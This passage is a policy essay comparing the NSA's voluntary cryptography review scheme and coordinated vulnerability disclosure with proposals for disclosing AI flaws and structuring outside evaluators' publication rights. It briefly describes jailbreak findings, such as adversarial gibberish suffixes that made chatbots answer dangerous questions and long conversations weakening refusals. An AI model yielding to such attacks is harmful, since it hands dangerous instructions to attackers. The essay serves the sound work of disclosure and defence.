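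These figures leave out anyone who avoided a sensitive topic in the first place. They also don't cover pressure outside the scheme. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that in 1989 the NSA told Xerox it would prefer the company not to publish a paper by Merkle, who by then worked there. Xerox had shown the paper to the government to get an export licence, not through the voluntary scheme. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it.

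John Gilmore, a computer consultant who had a copy, sent the paper to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Gilmore (1989) claimed in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Xerox denied that pressure from the agency had influenced its decision. If Gilmore was right, the NSA had more influence as a customer than it could have had through the review scheme, where authors were free to refuse.

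The NSA also influenced research grants. When Adleman applied to the National Science Foundation for money, the agency offered to pay instead. Adleman protested because he feared his work would be classified, and he eventually got the Foundation's grant.

It isn't clear when the scheme ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied, but the National Research Council reported in 1996 that it was still running. The Council was writing closer to the events, though a voluntary scheme can formally continue long after most people have stopped using it. Inman also said that foreign governments adopted the new cryptography more slowly than he had expected, so it did less damage.

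### How do AI review clauses compare?

The table sets the NSA's scheme beside two of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators.

| | NSA scheme | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the findings come from | The author's own research | Internal systems, records and staff | A chapter of the company's risk report |
| Can the author publish over an objection? | Yes | Yes, except for material in narrow agreed categories | No |
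| What happens in a dispute? | A committee of five gives its view | METR can object publicly | Anthropic decides |

Cryptographers could be independent of the NSA because they had made their discoveries without its help. Evaluators get their evidence from the AI company and in return accept limits on what they can disclose, which is reasonable if the limits cover only real secrets.

Companies also have a more obvious conflict of interest than the NSA did. Anthropic and OpenAI check reports about themselves, whereas the NSA checked mathematics papers, few of which could have embarrassed it. A neutral appeal would therefore be more useful in AI than it was in cryptography, yet the cryptographers had one and METR has only the right to complain. The NSA's committee wasn't fully independent, since both the people who chose its members worked for the government. A company and an evaluator could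 set up a similar committee, with most of its members chosen by someone else, and let it read the disputed passages in confidence.

AI companies could copy the NSA's record-keeping more easily. They could publish how many outside reports they had reviewed, changed and blocked without revealing trade secrets, and the NSA published similar counts during the Cold War.

The scheme should not extend to all AI safety research. Wallerstein thought it suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers who produced fewer than 100 papers a year, the NSA had the expertise to judge them, and dangerous papers were rare. AI safety is a much larger field. The NSA also worried that one "blockbuster" paper could slip through and do serious damage. A voluntary scheme can't prevent that in any field.

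### How computer security handles flaws

Software flaws pose a different problem because usually only the vendor can fix them. In the 1990s, many researchers complained that vendors ignored private reports for months, and some began to publish flaws on mailing lists immediately. Vendors complained that this gave criminals the means to attack before customers could protect themselves. Both complaints were fair, and the dispute led to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice that gives each side part of what it wanted.

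Suppose a researcher finds that a hospital booking system will show anyone's medical records to a visitor who edits the web address. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, with enough detail for the vendor's engineers to reproduce it. The vendor then has a fixed period to release a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. When the period ends, the researcher publishes the flaw, whether or not the vendor has fixed it.

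If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors use the same faulty code, the researcher can turn to a neutral coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988 after a self-copying program disabled a large part of the early internet. The center contacts all the affected vendors and tries to get them to release their repairs together, because attackers can use the first repair to find the same flaw in other vendors' products. It normally publishes the flaw after 45 days.

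The deadline seems to make vendors act. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues reported in 2010 that, once a flaw became public, a vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Google's Project Zero found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. This is good evidence that disclosure speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence that it makes customers safer, since many install repairs late. Vendors may also respond faster to Google than to a student.

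### Can the same process work for AI?

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams have not yet adopted this culture of disclosure. They want AI and computer-security red teams to merge, partly so that the AI teams can use existing disclosure rules. The two groups have little contact now. The paper cites an earlier review of 69 papers on computer-security red teams, none of which mentioned attacking the AI part of a system.

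AI flaws strain the process in three ways. First, the same flaw can affect several companies at once. In 2023, researchers led from Carnegie Mellon found strings of apparent gibberish that made open models answer dangerous questions, and many also worked on the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers told the companies before publishing. Academics with few industry contacts would find that harder, and they would also struggle to identify all the businesses that had built products on those models. A coordinator could notify the companies and identify those businesses for them.

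Many AI flaws also have no clean fix. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines. But researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and they have made little progress on preventing it. When a 90-day disclosure deadline passes, the researcher may have to choose between publishing an attack that still works and keeping quiet indefinitely.

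Computer security also has flaws with no general fix, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. Companies block the attacks they know about and add other protections to make new ones harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable AI weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate flaw. A researcher could then tell the public that long conversations make a model less likely to refuse, while giving the company more time to block the exact wording that produced instructions for a weapon. This would work less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

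The third difficulty is that a company may not be able to reproduce the failure. If a jailbreak works once in 50 attempts and an engineer tries it 20 times, the chance of seeing nothing is

(1 − 0.02)^20 ≈ 67%

The engineer would probably close the report as a mistake. It takes about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. After a repair, it takes about as many attempts without a failure to show that the rate has probably fallen below 2%. This is another reason to record attempts that do not trigger the failure, and companies should report theirs when they say they have fixed something.

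In March 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They used the term "flaws" instead of "vulnerabilities" so that the system would also cover problems such as bias, which a security team might reject. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules. Companies would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour. A shared centre would pass each report to every affected company.

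The safe harbour has made the most visible progress, through HackerOne's standard terms, though it is unclear how widely companies have adopted them. The shared centre is more contentious. Sinha and colleagues oppose separate centres for AI, arguing that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the software around it. They may be right, but several of them work at the institute that runs the CERT Coordination Center, which would gain work if AI companies used the existing system. A security coordinator would also need new staff to judge problems such as a chatbot encouraging eating disorders.

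Disclosure suits academics because they can take part without an invitation, but it doesn't give them access to unreleased models or internal records. Embedded evaluators have that access, and they could still use a disclosure deadline. Their contract could give the company 30 days to correct errors and request redactions. After that, the evaluator could publish everything outside the agreed categories, even if the company hadn't replied.
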